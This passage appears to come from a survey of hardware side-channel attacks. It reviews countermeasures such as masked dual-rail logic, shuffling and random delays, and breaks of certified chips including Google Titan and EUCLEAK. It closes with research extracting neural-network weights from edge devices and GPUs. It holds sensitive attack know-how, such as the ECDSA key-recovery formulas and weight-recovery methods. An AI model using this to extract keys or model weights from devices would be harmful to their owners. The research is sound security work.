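Balancing wires was difficult, so in 2005 Popp and Mangard proposed masked dual-rail precharge logic (MDPL) to avoid it. A random bit, shared by the whole circuit, determines which wire of each pair stands for which value. If one wire needs slightly more charge than the other, the excess should fall on 0s and 1s equally often and average out. Their circuit was 4.5 times the size of an ordinary one and ran at half the speed, but it needed no special routing, and attacks on simulated power data did not find the key.

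Suzuki and Saeki tested this idea with 32 AND gates on a reprogrammable chip, using 200,000 measurements for each experiment. The mask reduced the leakage from unequal wires but did not stop early propagation, and the resulting leakage became easy to see when they deliberately delayed some inputs. Their circuit held no key, so the experiment showed a leak but not key recovery.

A manufactured chip soon confirmed the problem. Popp, Kirschbaum and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Masked Logic Style MDPL on a Prototype Chip*, built the same small microcontroller in three kinds of logic and measured each while it moved one byte between two places in memory. From the highest correlation they calculated how many traces an attack on that operation would need:

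| Logic style | Highest correlation | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.307 | 279 |
| Dual-rail, balanced wires, no mask | 0.025 | 43,201 |
| MDPL | 0.239 | 471 |

MDPL, the most elaborate of the three, was barely better than no protection. The unmasked dual-rail version did well because its custom gates waited for all their inputs before switching. In the MDPL version, hundreds of gates switched at times that depended on the data. But when Popp and colleagues attacked the chip's AES coprocessor, they found no significant leak in either the MDPL or the unmasked dual-rail version, using up to a million traces. They suspected that the coprocessor's more regular design had kept arrival times close together, but did not confirm this.

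The mask bit was itself a weakness. Tiri and Schaumont had already raised this objection to random switching logic, an earlier style with a single mask bit, in *Changing the odds against Masked Logic*. They argued that one random bit adds at most one bit of uncertainty to the power use, and that an attacker can easily deduce it. The next year, they extended the argument to MDPL in *Masking and Dual-rail Logic Don't Add Up*, pointing out that the mask puts the whole circuit into one of two mirror-image states. If the wires are unbalanced, the two states draw slightly different total power, so a reading above or below the average reveals the mask.

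They checked this on the layout of a complete AES circuit with about 16,000 dual-rail gates, calculating its power use from the capacitance of each wire. A standard attack using a million simulated measurements did not reveal any key byte. After they filtered out the mask's effect, 2,000 measurements were enough to reveal the first key bytes. The calculation left out electronic noise and fine timing, so a real chip would be harder to attack, but the ratio between the two figures shows how much of the protection depended on the single-bit mask.

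Until 2009 the attack had only been simulated. That year De Mulder, Gierlichs and colleagues reported in *Practical DPA Attacks on MDPL* that they had successfully attacked a prototype chip, and that the changing mask made the circuit more vulnerable than a fixed mask would have. Improved MDPL, whose gates wait for all inputs, needed many more gates than the original and still leaked. In 2012 Moradi and colleagues reported in *Masked Dual-Rail Precharge Logic Encounters State-of-the-Art Power Analysis Methods* that they had applied all the relevant attacks to a 180-nanometre prototype and found its AES core vulnerable.

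These repairs eventually led to a stronger design, a style of masked dual-rail logic that Leiserson, Marson and Wachs presented in 2014. It is free of both glitches and early propagation and needs no special routing. Zhang and colleagues report that tests on a reprogrammable chip found no significant leak in up to 200 million traces.

### Filtered supplies and added noise

A designer can also leave the logic as it is and separate it from the outside power supply. Tokunaga and Blaauw placed small capacitors between the two. Each capacitor charges from the supply, feeds the AES circuit, then discharges to a fixed level before it charges again, so every refill should draw the same amount of charge. On their 2010 test chip, correlation analysis broke an unprotected AES circuit after 10,000 traces but failed against the protected one with 10 million. The capacitors added only 7.2% to the area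 and 33% to the power use, but halved the circuit's speed.

Results like this may not carry over from one chip to the next. In 2015 Gornik and colleagues gave individual logic gates their own capacitors and tested several chips from the same wafer. Some resisted attack well and others had almost no protection. The team traced the difference to the tiny wires they had attached to connect each chip to its package. An earlier evaluation by Plos also found that data can leak through a chip's input and output pins, and Zhang and colleagues note that neither of the later teams tested for this.

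Noise generators are circuits that switch at random while the cipher runs. They have to cover the whole protected area, because noise from one corner may not reach every place where the signal escapes. The noise also has to be at the same frequencies as the signal, or an attacker can filter it out. Other work on a large chip also creates noise, but large chips often shut down idle parts to save energy, which can leave a cipher circuit running with little noise around it. An accelerator may therefore hide the signal much better when it is busy than when it is idle.

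### Delays, shuffling and unsteady clocks

Differential power analysis compares the same moment across many traces, so an attacker needs the traces to line up. *DPA-Resistance without routing constraints?* (Gierlichs, 2007) lists random execution order and random interruptions among the software methods for preventing this alignment, and a sliding clock among the circuit methods.

Shuffling is the easiest of these to quantify. Each round of AES includes sixteen table lookups, which the chip can perform in any order. At any moment, the value the attacker has predicted is present in only one trace out of sixteen on average, so the correlation falls to a sixteenth and the attacker needs 16², or 256, times as many traces. But an attacker can add up the readings from all sixteen moments. The sum always contains the right value together with fifteen unrelated ones, so the correlation falls only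 to a quarter and the attacker needs only 16 times as many traces. In 2000, Clavier, Coron and Dabbous published an attack that adds readings over a sliding window. Shuffling slows the chip only slightly, but a cipher has few independent operations to reorder. A neural network layer has many more, and designers have tried shuffling there too.

Random delays vary when the target operation occurs in each run. The simplest delays are dummy instructions that do nothing, but these draw noticeably less power than real work, so an attacker can recognize them and cut them out of the trace. Attackers can also align traces by matching their patterns, stretching or compressing the traces where necessary.

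In 2009 and 2010, designers proposed ways of choosing the delays that made the target's position vary more. They were defending against an attacker who adds up readings over a window, because a target that moves further requires a wider window, which contains more noise. The 2010 analysis assumed that the attacker would not stretch the traces to realign them.

In *Efficient Removal of Random Delays from Embedded Software Implementations* (2012), Durvaux, Renauld and colleagues used hidden Markov models to remove the delays from power traces. These models treat a running program as a series of unseen steps, each with a typical pattern of power use. Given a trace, such a model finds the most likely series of steps, including which of them are delays. An attacker who can remove the delays doesn't need to add up readings over a wide window, and choosing better delay lengths then gives little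 extra protection.

Varying the clock speed has a similar weakness. In 2005 Yang and colleagues proposed changing a chip's clock speed and voltage at random. Two years later Baddam and Zwolinski simulated part of an AES circuit with this defence and extracted the key. Each clock tick causes a burst of current, so they could read the clock speed from the trace. Each speed was paired with one voltage, so they could also infer the voltage and correct for both.

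Avirneni and Somani then broke the link between speed and voltage. They simulated 500 attacks on a single AES table, each using 10,000 traces. The correct key byte ranked first only twice, about as often as random guessing among the 256 candidates would find it. Zhang and colleagues considered the evidence preliminary because it came from simulation.

### Networks that learn to find the signal

All the attacks on timing described so far need a person to work out how the traces have been disturbed. Cagli, Dumas and Prouff (2017), in *Convolutional Neural Networks with Data Augmentation against Jitter-Based Countermeasures*, used a neural network for that step. A convolutional network passes small pattern detectors along its input, so it can detect a feature even when the feature moves, a property that image recognition also relies on. The attacker trains the network on traces from a device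 whose secret values are known, then applies it to the target. The attacker does not have to realign the traces first or choose which moments to examine.

The main obstacle was a shortage of training data, because a network trained on too few examples memorizes them. Cagli and colleagues enlarged the training set with artificially distorted copies of real traces, a method called data augmentation. They tested it on traces misaligned by several kinds of countermeasure, including traces from a secure hardware implementation on a modern chip whose clock jitter they had increased. The networks performed very well, and the team presented them as an efficient alternative to the best existing attacks that train on a practice device.

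Later work found that convolutional networks tolerate only limited shifts on their own, and that large misalignments of the kind found in practice can still defeat them. Training on shifted copies helps considerably, in some experiments improving the attack by as much as a factor of ten. *A systematic study of data augmentation for protected AES implementations* (Li and Perin, 2024) compares ways to distort the training data for AES implementations with both masking and hiding. The networks used to recover masked Kyber messages are part of the same development.

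A learned attack usually requires a practice device and many traces with known data. Jitter and delays should protect a chip better when the attacker has no similar device, though Clavier's window method and several of the alignment methods need no practice device.

### Hiding as a source of noise for masking

Few specialists now expect hiding to protect a chip on its own. Standaert calls noise "an ingredient – not the solution". Masking needs noise, and hiding can supply it. Extra shares then amplify the effect of hiding, provided that hiding weakens each share's signal equally and the shares leak independently.

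In 2011, Güneysu and Moradi combined masking, a randomized clock and added noise on one reprogrammable chip. The chip resisted various first-order attacks using up to 100 million traces, but that result does not extend to higher-order attacks.

MDPL also combined masking with hiding, but it failed because its one mask bit determined the state of thousands of gates at once. The mask produced a strong signal of its own, so an attacker could remove it before attacking the key. Designers therefore have to test a combination as a whole, as researchers did when they dissected the masked and shuffled AES that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had published. Zhang and colleagues add a precaution that does not depend on the circuit, which is to replace the key before an attacker can collect enough traces to recover it.

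## Certified products that were broken, and how to read the record

Most of the attacks described so far targeted test chips, public code or simulations. Buyers of secure chips usually rely on a certificate, which an official body issues after a laboratory has tried to attack the product. Attackers have still broken several certified products, and how they did so affects how much anyone should trust similar assurances for AI hardware.

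### How evaluators judge a chip

Common Criteria is the main international framework for certifying secure chips. Under the French scheme that Masure describes, a laboratory tests the developer's security claims, and the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, then issues the certificate. BSI issues certificates in Germany. The European Union now also has a common scheme, and only national agencies may issue certificates at its "high" level, according to a BSI certification report (2026).

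The laboratory assumes that a determined attacker can defeat almost any chip, so it estimates how much effort an attack would take. It gives points for the time required, the attacker's expertise and knowledge of the design, the number of sample chips, and the equipment. It scores discovering an attack separately from repeating it on another device. The resistance scale, AVA_VAN, runs from 1 to 5. A smartcard chip reaches level 5 only if every successful attack the laboratory can devise scores at least 31 points.

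A leakage test asks a narrower question, which is whether the traces depend on the data at all. The international standard ISO/IEC 17825 uses Welch's t-test for this. The laboratory records one group of traces while the chip processes a fixed input and another while it processes random inputs. For each moment it then computes

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the average of a group, s² its variance and n the number of traces in it. By convention, a value beyond 4.5 in either direction counts as a leak. The same formula works for the smartcard that Kocher and colleagues measured, with the traces sorted by one bit. The gap of 5 units there would cross the threshold with about 175 traces in each group.

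The test is quick, and the laboratory does not have to devise an attack. But a pass means only that the test found no difference at any single moment with the number of traces used, and a failure does not prove that an attacker could recover the key. In 2019 Whitnall and Oswald examined the 2016 edition of the standard and found serious problems with its statistics.

### The chip in Google's Titan key

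Google's Titan Security Key, on sale since July 2018, is a small device that proves its owner's identity at login by signing a website's challenge with a private key. Anyone who extracts that key can build a working copy of the device. Titan stores the key in an NXP A7005a, a secure element, which is a simple microcontroller designed to protect keys even when an attacker has the chip. The A7005a shares its characteristics with NXP's P5x family, which held Common Criteria certificates until at least 2015. In *A Side Journey To Titan*, Roche, Lomné and colleagues (2021) extracted a private key from the A7005a by recording its radio emissions.

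Titan signs with ECDSA, a method based on elliptic curves. For every signature the chip draws a new secret random number k, called the nonce. It computes one part of the signature, r, from k, and the other part as

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod N

where h is a digest of the message, d the private key and N a public constant. Since r, s and h are all public, anyone who learns k for a single signature can calculate the private key:

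d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod N

An attacker who learns only a few bits of k for each of many signatures can also use lattice algorithms to combine those bits and find d.

To protect the calculation, NXP's designers had made it always take the same number of steps and had added random delays. The chip processed k two bits at a time and added one of three stored points on the curve for each pair. When the pair was 00, which called for no addition, the chip added a randomly chosen point anyway and discarded the result. But the designers had not blinded k. In blinding, the public-key counterpart of masking, the chip combines a secret number with a random one before calculating with it.

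Roche and colleagues could tell from the emissions which stored point the chip was using. The dummy additions hid only some of the information. For example, when the chip used the first point, the pair was either 01 or a disguised 00, so the first bit was 0 either way. On a practice card, the team learned about 27 bits of each 256-bit nonce with 99% accuracy. On the Titan, they recorded 6,000 signatures and kept the 156 nonces that looked most useful. Seven of these contained errors, but the calculation still succeeded after a few tens of attempts on random subsets.

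The random delays did slow the team down. They report several months of failed attempts to line up the traces and find a leak. They judged that blinding would have made the attack much harder but would not have removed the leak. Choosing new random coordinates for the stored points at each use would have removed it completely.

The team also needed a practice device, because Titan does not let its user choose or read the private key. Public certification reports helped them find a smartcard with a similar chip that they could load with their own keys. According to *sec-certs* (2023), a study of certification practice by Janovsky and colleagues, the team later spent between half a day and a day searching such reports for other products that might be affected. The study's software linked the vulnerability to seven certificates.

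PortSwigger's *This NXP side-channel attack can clone Google Titan 2FA keys* reports Google's response that the attack did not materially undermine Titan's protection against remote access. That is a fair defence of a device meant mainly to stop phishing. But a secure element is meant to resist people who are holding it, so the attack did break NXP's chip. NinjaLab, which did the research, still considered a Titan safer than no security key. It advised people who might face such an attack to switch to a model with no known vulnerability, and added that the YubiKeys then on sale used a newer Infineon chip and were unaffected as far as it knew.

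### EUCLEAK and the Infineon library

Three years later NinjaLab broke the Infineon chip as well. The leak came from a different step of ECDSA, the calculation of k⁻¹. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reports that Infineon's software library used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a chain of divisions in which the number of steps and how long each one takes depend on the input. An attacker who recorded the timing of these steps could therefore work out the number the chip was inverting.

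Infineon's designers had anticipated a leak at this point and blinded the nonce. The chip drew a random number m, computed

k′ = k·m mod N

and inverted k′ instead of k. Multiplying the result by m then gave k⁻¹. The timing therefore revealed k′, which would have been useless to an attacker if m had been as long as k. But k had 256 bits and m only 32, so there were about 4.3 billion possible values of m, few enough for a computer to search. Infineon's repair was to make m as long as the nonce.

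The two attacks compare as follows:

| | Titan (NXP) | YubiKey 5 (Infineon) |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2021 | 2024 |
| Missing or failed defence | Nonce not blinded | Blinding number too short |
| Cost of equipment | About $12,000 | About €10,000 |
| What the attacker must open | Case and chip package | Case only |
| Time with the device | About 10 hours | A few minutes of recording, plus opening the case |
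| Calculation afterwards | Less than a day | About a day, perhaps under an hour with more development |
| Research beforehand | Several months to find the leak | Two years, with long pauses |

For the YubiKey recordings, Roche used a better oscilloscope that added about €30,000 to the cost, but was confident that the cheaper one would have been good enough.

The flaw had existed for more than 14 years, during which the chips and the vulnerable part of the library passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, at level 5 for most products and level 4 for the security chips used in computers. Roche demonstrated the full attack on two products and gave strong evidence that it would work on two more. The number of affected products is uncertain, because large smartcard makers often write their own libraries for Infineon's chips. For example, in heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, a BSI spokesperson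 said that German official documents do not use the chip with the vulnerable library.

Infineon had a working patch by July 2024. The security-key maker Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and shipped new keys in May. Its customers cannot update older keys because Yubico blocks firmware updates, fearing they would introduce new weaknesses. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) rates the problem's severity as moderate (4.9 out of 10) and offers no replacement programme.

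Certificates were slow to reflect the flaw. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some certified products met the criteria only with updated software and needed recertification. Roche's *EUCLEAK* (2025), presented at a conference in March 2025, showed nine new level-5 certificates for Infineon chips, each marked "Vulnerable ECC Library". A certification report from BSI (2025) lists four optional versions of the library for one group of chips, and Roche's table shows three of them as affected and one as repaired. The list does not prove that new products have the flaw, because a certificate can restrict how customers use a listed version. But a buyer has to ask which version a product runs, as well as check that the chip is certified.

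### Encrypted designs on reprogrammable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a reprogrammable chip that loads its circuit design from a file, called a bitstream, each time it powers up. The file often contains a company's most valuable engineering work and usually sits in a separate memory chip that anyone holding the product can read. Xilinx, a leading FPGA maker, therefore let customers encrypt the file and built a decryption engine into the FPGA. This case resembles model weights on an edge device more than any other older case does, because one small key protects a large secret file stored outside the processor.

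*A New FPGA Vulnerability?* (Wirbel, July 2011) reported that a team at Ruhr University Bochum had recovered the encryption keys from two Xilinx FPGA families, Virtex-4 and Virtex-5. Researchers had already used similar attacks on older FPGAs with the Triple-DES cipher, but this was the first success against engines using AES. Xilinx had introduced Virtex-4 in 2004, so the weakness had existed for about seven years. The engines had no countermeasures against power analysis, so the attack did not defeat any. Each engine decrypted the whole configuration file under one key, which gave the team enough measurements from a single power-up. Xilinx could not repair chips already sold, because the engine is part of the silicon.

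Xilinx added key rolling, the precaution Zhang and colleagues recommended, to a later family, Zynq UltraScale+. The encryption engine changes its key after a number of data blocks that the customer chooses. Hettwer, Leger and colleagues (2021), in *Side-Channel Analysis of the Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+ Encryption Engine*, attacked the engine with several new deep-learning methods. They could not recover every byte of the key, so they used the results to recommend how often customers should change it, since changing it too rarely loses much of the protection.

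Bitstream encryption can also fail without any power measurement. *A Cautionary Note on Protecting Xilinx' UltraScale(+) Bitstream Encryption and Authentication Engine*, a 2022 paper from Ruhr University Bochum, follows up on Starbleed, an earlier attack by the same researchers on Xilinx's 7-series chips. Starbleed used a design error to make the chip reveal the decrypted bitstream, so stronger masking or hiding would not have prevented it.

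### Masking and shuffling together in ANSSI's AES

ANSSI published its own protected version of AES as open source to encourage research. It runs on a common type of 32-bit microcontroller and combines masking with shuffling. It masks each secret byte x with two random numbers instead of one:

masked value = (m × x) ⊕ a

where × is a special multiplication for bytes and m is never zero. Multiplication alone would leave a gap, because m × 0 is always 0. The second mask, a, closes it.

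Bronchain and Standaert (2019), in *Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, recovered a chip's full key with fewer than 2,000 measurements, although a preliminary leakage assessment had found no dependence on the data in up to 100,000. They attacked each countermeasure separately. In a practice phase, they knew the chip's random numbers and learned how these affected the measurements. During the attack, they combined information from many moments in each measurement and tried the remaining keys in order of likelihood.

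The two results are compatible because the first assessment looked for visible signs of the data, whereas the attack combined many weak signs that were hard to interpret individually. But a buyer who took the assessment's 100,000 measurements as a safe limit would have overestimated the security at least fiftyfold.

Bronchain and Standaert attribute their success to the low noise of such microcontrollers, not to design errors, and expect that strong protection on these chips would need many more shares. ANSSI had also labelled the code for educational use only. The attack was therefore not a break as defined above, but it is the best public test of a careful combination of masking and hiding.

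It was also a test of open evaluation. In their talk slides, Bronchain and Standaert (2020) contrast this with closed evaluation, in which the evaluator has limited knowledge and control of the product. They argue that some certification practices encourage closed evaluation, although it makes the physical assumptions behind a defence harder to check. Parts of their attack were trivial to carry out by hand with the source code but hard to automate without it, even using machine learning.

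A secret design therefore slows down attackers, and the points system rewards this, but the delay is temporary. The Titan and EUCLEAK teams both reconstructed secret software from its emissions. Checking a signature involves no secret, so designers had removed countermeasures from that operation to make it faster, and both teams used it to learn how the rest of the software worked.

However, secrecy does not explain why the Infineon flaw went unnoticed, because certification laboratories have access to the source code. Roche pointed this out when Infineon offered a patched chip for testing. Roche declined the offer and left the check to the laboratories, because confirming the repair without the code would have been difficult.

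### Repeated failures and long-hidden flaws

One could argue from these cases that today's hardware protections against physical attack will probably fail too, because designers have repeatedly relied on false assumptions, flaws have stayed hidden for years and attacks keep getting cheaper. On this argument, buyers should distrust any such protection.

The record clearly supports the first premise, but the failures were of different kinds. Glitches showed that a model of how circuits behave was wrong. In the Titan and Infineon chips, the theory was sound but the designers had applied it incompletely. Beckers, Wouters and colleagues found the same pattern in open-source masked versions of AES (*Provable Secure Software Masking in the Real-World*, 2022). They recovered keys with first-order attacks, which masking should prevent, and found software bugs and wrongly configured random number generators.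 They stressed that none of this was an attack on the theory of masking.

Failures of this second kind are more worrying for AI hardware because a better theory would not prevent them. Makers of secure elements keep their chips and software as simple as possible so that experts can audit them, yet flaws have still got through. An AI accelerator is far more complex, and its maker cannot give up as much speed or as many features to make it simpler.

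The Infineon case is strong evidence that flaws can stay hidden, but the 80 evaluations that missed this one were probably not fully independent. They covered related chips with the same library, and laboratories may have relied on earlier results. If each evaluation had had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, all 80 would have missed it only about once in 4,600 cases, so either the chance was much lower or the evaluations were not independent. A long list of certificates for one component is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of separate tests. For the same reason, EUCLEAK counts as one failure rather than 80.

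### What goes unpublished

Researchers publish successful attacks far more often than unsuccessful ones. Suppose they study 100 chips and break 10, then publish all 10 breaks but only 2 of the 90 failed attempts. A reader would see 10 breaks in 12 studies and might conclude that most chips fail, when the true rate is 10%. Nobody knows the real numbers for secure chips, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the public record.

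EUCLEAK was almost never published. Roche first looked for a weakness in the longest calculation in ECDSA, where the Titan had leaked, and found none. His team noticed the timing leak in 2022, but its first attack failed, and it closed the project in the summer of 2023. If the team had not started again in early 2024, the chip would have kept its clean record. When research on a chip goes unpublished, the defence may have held, or the researchers may have stopped just before finding a real flaw.

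Other breaks are deliberately kept secret. Manufacturers and laboratories fix some flaws before a product goes on sale, and because outsiders don't hear about those flaws, published products look worse than the industry's real standard. Intelligence agencies and criminals have good reason not to announce a working attack, which makes published products look better than that standard.

Another objection to the pessimistic reading is that many published targets were easy. The early FPGA engines had no countermeasures, and ANSSI's code was a teaching example. In 2020 Bronchain and Standaert themselves noted that the published attacks on real products did not reflect certified ones. The objection is weaker now, because the Titan attack appeared a few months later and EUCLEAK followed in 2024. Both attacks broke chips from major manufacturers, and Infineon's had current certificates at the highest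 level. But two cases are few compared with the number of certified chips.

### Are attacks getting cheaper?

The two security-key attacks needed similar equipment, but the first took hours of recording and the second took minutes. This isn't evidence of a trend toward faster attacks, because the chips had different flaws and Infineon's happened to leak more useful information per signature. Well-defended chips have become much harder to attack. Attackers could extract keys from early unprotected chips with a few thousand traces, whereas the masked dual-rail design of 2014 showed no significant leak in 200 million.

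Attackers have moved on to harder targets. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) reports recovering ECDSA secrets from modern phone-class chips, even though their small transistors and high clock speeds might be expected to protect them. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) explains that earlier physical attacks on ECDSA depended on weaknesses that do not occur in constant-time code, which takes the same time whatever the secret is. It presents a power attack that can recognize nonces beginning with up to nine zero bytes.

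Attacks become easier most predictably after publication, because later attackers can skip the search for a flaw. In late 2024, a request led the security company NCC Group to try repeating the EUCLEAK attack, and Kondziela (2025) reports in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that it succeeded. The points system allows for this difference by scoring discovery and repetition separately. A chip's owner should therefore expect the chip's protection to weaken suddenly when a paper describes an attack on it, especially if the owner cannot update the chip.

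Expert labour was the largest cost in both security-key attacks, so AI tools could make such attacks easier by reducing it. Software already does some of the work. The Titan team used a clustering algorithm to sort its traces, and neural networks can find signals that delays have scattered. There seems to be little public evidence so far on how much current AI systems help with the rest, such as reconstructing an unknown program from its emissions. Bronchain and Standaert found that machine learning struggled with some steps, but that was in 2019, so their finding does not show what today's systems can do. If AI reduces the time and expertise an attack needs, the attack will score fewer points. An unchanged chip that narrowly reached level 5 could then fall below the threshold.

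### Better proofs and remaining deterrence

Designers now have better tools than in 1999, including programs such as maskVerif and SILVER that check masked circuits automatically. These programs take a description of the circuit and test whether any group of wires up to a chosen size carries information about the secret. A circuit with 1,000 wires has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so the programs use mathematical shortcuts or check small blocks separately. This exhaustive search can catch the errors in higher-order masking that designers and reviewers missed.

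The tools check a model of the circuit, and a real chip may behave differently. The security company CryptoExperts therefore took masked programs that already had a security proof and looked for leaks when they ran on an actual chip. Proofs of masking would also not have covered the Infineon flaw, because it involved timing. Other tools look for timing that depends on secrets. One of these might have flagged the inversion, but the designers could have dismissed the warning because they believed the blinding was sufficient.

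A protection that an expert can defeat may still stop most attackers. To copy a YubiKey, a thief has to take it, open it, record its emissions and return it before the owner notices. The thief must repeat the recording for each account, and for many accounts also needs the password. NinjaLab still recommends using an affected key over logging in without one. A US government assessment included in a GCVE vulnerability record (2024) found no exploitation of the flaw, but it dates from the day of publication and so doesn't cover later use.

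The strength of this deterrence depends on the value of the secret. Two years of specialist work and €10,000 of equipment would be a poor investment for reading one person's email, but a minor expense for obtaining a secret that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce.

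## What has been recovered from unprotected models on edge chips

The weights of a trained model can be valuable, and many companies ship theirs inside cameras, drones and cars that customers own. Since 2019, researchers have shown on several kinds of chip that weights leak in much the same way as cipher keys. None of the chips described here used masking or hiding to protect the model. Even so, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) wrote in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that they knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from an edge device. Three of them had worked on the two leading attacks on GPUs, so they had no obvious reason to play down the threat.

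### From microcontrollers to accelerators

In *CSI NN*, Batina and colleagues attacked two microcontrollers, an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. Such chips are slow and carry out one multiplication at a time, so each weight is used at a separate point in the trace. The attacker had physical access to the device, measured its radio emissions and timing, and knew the random inputs it was processing.

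According to *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), this attack revealed the number of layers and neurons in simple networks, the functions the neurons apply and the weights. In these networks, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. The attack also recovered weights from a convolutional network, which passes small filters along an image. It did not recover the biases or several of the layer settings, and Kurian and colleagues describe weight recovery on the 32-bit chip as unsuccessful.

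Fillo and colleagues have since recovered an exact weight from a 32-bit chip, though only one of the 67 in their network. The hardest wrong candidates to rule out were the true weight divided by 2, 4, 16 or 256. The chip stores each weight as digits and a separate power of two. Dividing by a power of two leaves the digits unchanged, so the chip's power use looks similar for all of these candidates.

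Other teams attacked accelerators, with narrower results. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* describes an attack on a highly parallel accelerator that recovered weights from a network's first two layers. It worked only for filters with one input channel and one output channel, whereas a colour image has three channels. On Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a commercial accelerator, one team recovered a few weights of a network with single-bit weights. Kurian and colleagues also list a cold-boot attack on the same product, which obtained weights from data left in memory after a restart. Masking the arithmetic would not have stopped that attack, because it did not use a side channel.

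### The first weights from a GPU

GPUs are harder to measure because they run hundreds of threads in parallel, and the timing of each thread varies from run to run. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025) reported the first recovery of weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. The team attacked the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, small NVIDIA computers for robots, cameras and similar products. Their main target was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights, which they filled with random weights instead of trained ones.

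The attack works because a GPU cannot compute a long sum in one step. It adds the products of weights and inputs in sequence:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ·xⱼ

Here sⱼ is the running total after j products. An attacker who knows the previous total and the input xⱼ can test guesses at the single weight wⱼ. The Jetson Nano used 16-bit weights, which left about 35,000 candidates between −5 and 5 for each one. The attacker can use the same recordings for every weight, so a larger network mainly adds computing time.

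The model on the Orin Nano used 8-bit weights, which have only 256 possible values each. But the board's GPU multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds the results in one instruction, so an attacker may have to guess all four weights at once, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The team avoided this by choosing inputs that made only one of the four weights matter. This is easy in the first layer, where the inputs come from outside, but harder in later layers, where they come from the network itself. The team did not get past the first layer on this board.

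The attacker in *BarraCUDA* knows the network's architecture, has an identical device to practise on and can open the target. The team removed the heat sinks from both boards, a Jetson Nano and an Orin Nano. Recording the traces took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, and aligning them took another day or two. Each weight then took five or six minutes to calculate, and many could be calculated in parallel. The team judged that recovering a full model was beyond its own computing resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines on preventing physical access.

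A 2024 version of the paper lists 9,564 parameters as extracted from two layers on the Jetson Nano, but a thief might not have been able to recover them all correctly. Qaiss and colleagues later simulated the attack on 864 weights in the first layer and 288 in the second. When their simulation was consistent with the original results, it recovered about 86% of the first group exactly and 76% of the second. Following the original method, they also gave the attack the true values of all earlier weights each time it guessed a new one. A thief would have only the earlier guesses, including any wrong ones.

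### Kraken and Tensor Cores

*BarraCUDA* attacked the general-purpose cores of the GPU. Modern networks run mostly on Tensor Cores, separate units that multiply blocks of numbers at once. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from these units for the first time, again on a Jetson Orin Nano. Their network had two layers of 32 filters, and each filter in the first layer had nine 8-bit weights. They recovered all 288 weights in that layer.

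The improvement came from a better prediction of what the chip does. GPU threads run in groups of 32, and at any moment a group multiplies the same weight by many different inputs. The earlier attack predicted the power use of one thread and treated the others as noise. *Kraken* predicts the total for all the results that depend on the same weight:

P = H₁ + H₂ + … + H₁₆

Here Hᵢ is the number of bits that flip when the GPU stores the i-th result. Part of what had been noise now counts as signal. The GPU also reuses each weight as the filter slides across the image, and the attacker can combine those moments too. For one weight, combining three moments ranked the correct value first after about 10,000 traces.

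The table compares the two *BarraCUDA* experiments, on general-purpose cores, with *Kraken*:

| | General-purpose cores, 16-bit weights | General-purpose cores, 8-bit weights | Tensor Cores, 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
| Network | EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B0 | Two small layers |
| Layers attacked | First two | First | First |
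| Parameters listed as recovered | 9,564 | 316 | 288 |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | About 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 100,000 to 300,000 on average |
| Inputs | Known to the attacker | Chosen by the attacker | Chosen by the attacker |
| Physical access | Heat sink removed | Heat sink removed | Bare chip exposed |

*Kraken* gives its average as 300,000 traces in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and compares this with millions for *BarraCUDA*. The difference is large for 16-bit weights, but the 2024 version of *BarraCUDA* reported an average of about 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of board, so the like-for-like gain is at most about threefold. *Kraken* achieved this gain on more parallel hardware running at a higher clock speed, which should have made the attack harder.

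The result also depended on favorable conditions. The silicon of the Orin Nano is exposed once the board is open, so the team did not have to etch away any packaging. The attacker again chose inputs that isolated one weight from the three it shares an instruction with. Horvath and colleagues expect recovering all four together to take more traces, and they describe extracting a full model as still challenging, largely because of the computing it requires.

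They also point out a leak that requires no measurement. Developers often compress weights to 8 bits by scaling each block so that the weight with the largest magnitude becomes 127 or −127. For example, the weights 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 become 51, −127 and 25. Anyone who knows where the blocks start and end therefore knows that each contains a 127 or −127. This reveals little about the weights, but it is known before the attack starts.

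### A language model measured from a metre away

In the exploratory part of *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues detected leakage from a desktop graphics card, the RTX 4090, through glass from 100 cm away. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, an open-weight language model with about a billion weights. From that distance, they also tried to identify three weights, one from each of three tables in the model's first layer.

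The team assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before each target weight. Because first-layer weights fall in a narrow range, each target had 5,106 candidate values. The team made 2 million recordings, averaging 500 for each of 4,000 inputs. The true value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

Random guessing would put the true value near the middle of the list, around place 2,550, so the signal clearly depends on the weights. But the attack identified only one of the three, using information a real attacker would not normally have. The team says that exploiting this leak is "not yet practical".

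Language models also prevent the shortcut that worked on the small image network, because they convert each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer. An attacker can control the text but cannot set those numbers freely. According to Horvath and colleagues, an attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores instead.

### Architecture leaks more readily than weights

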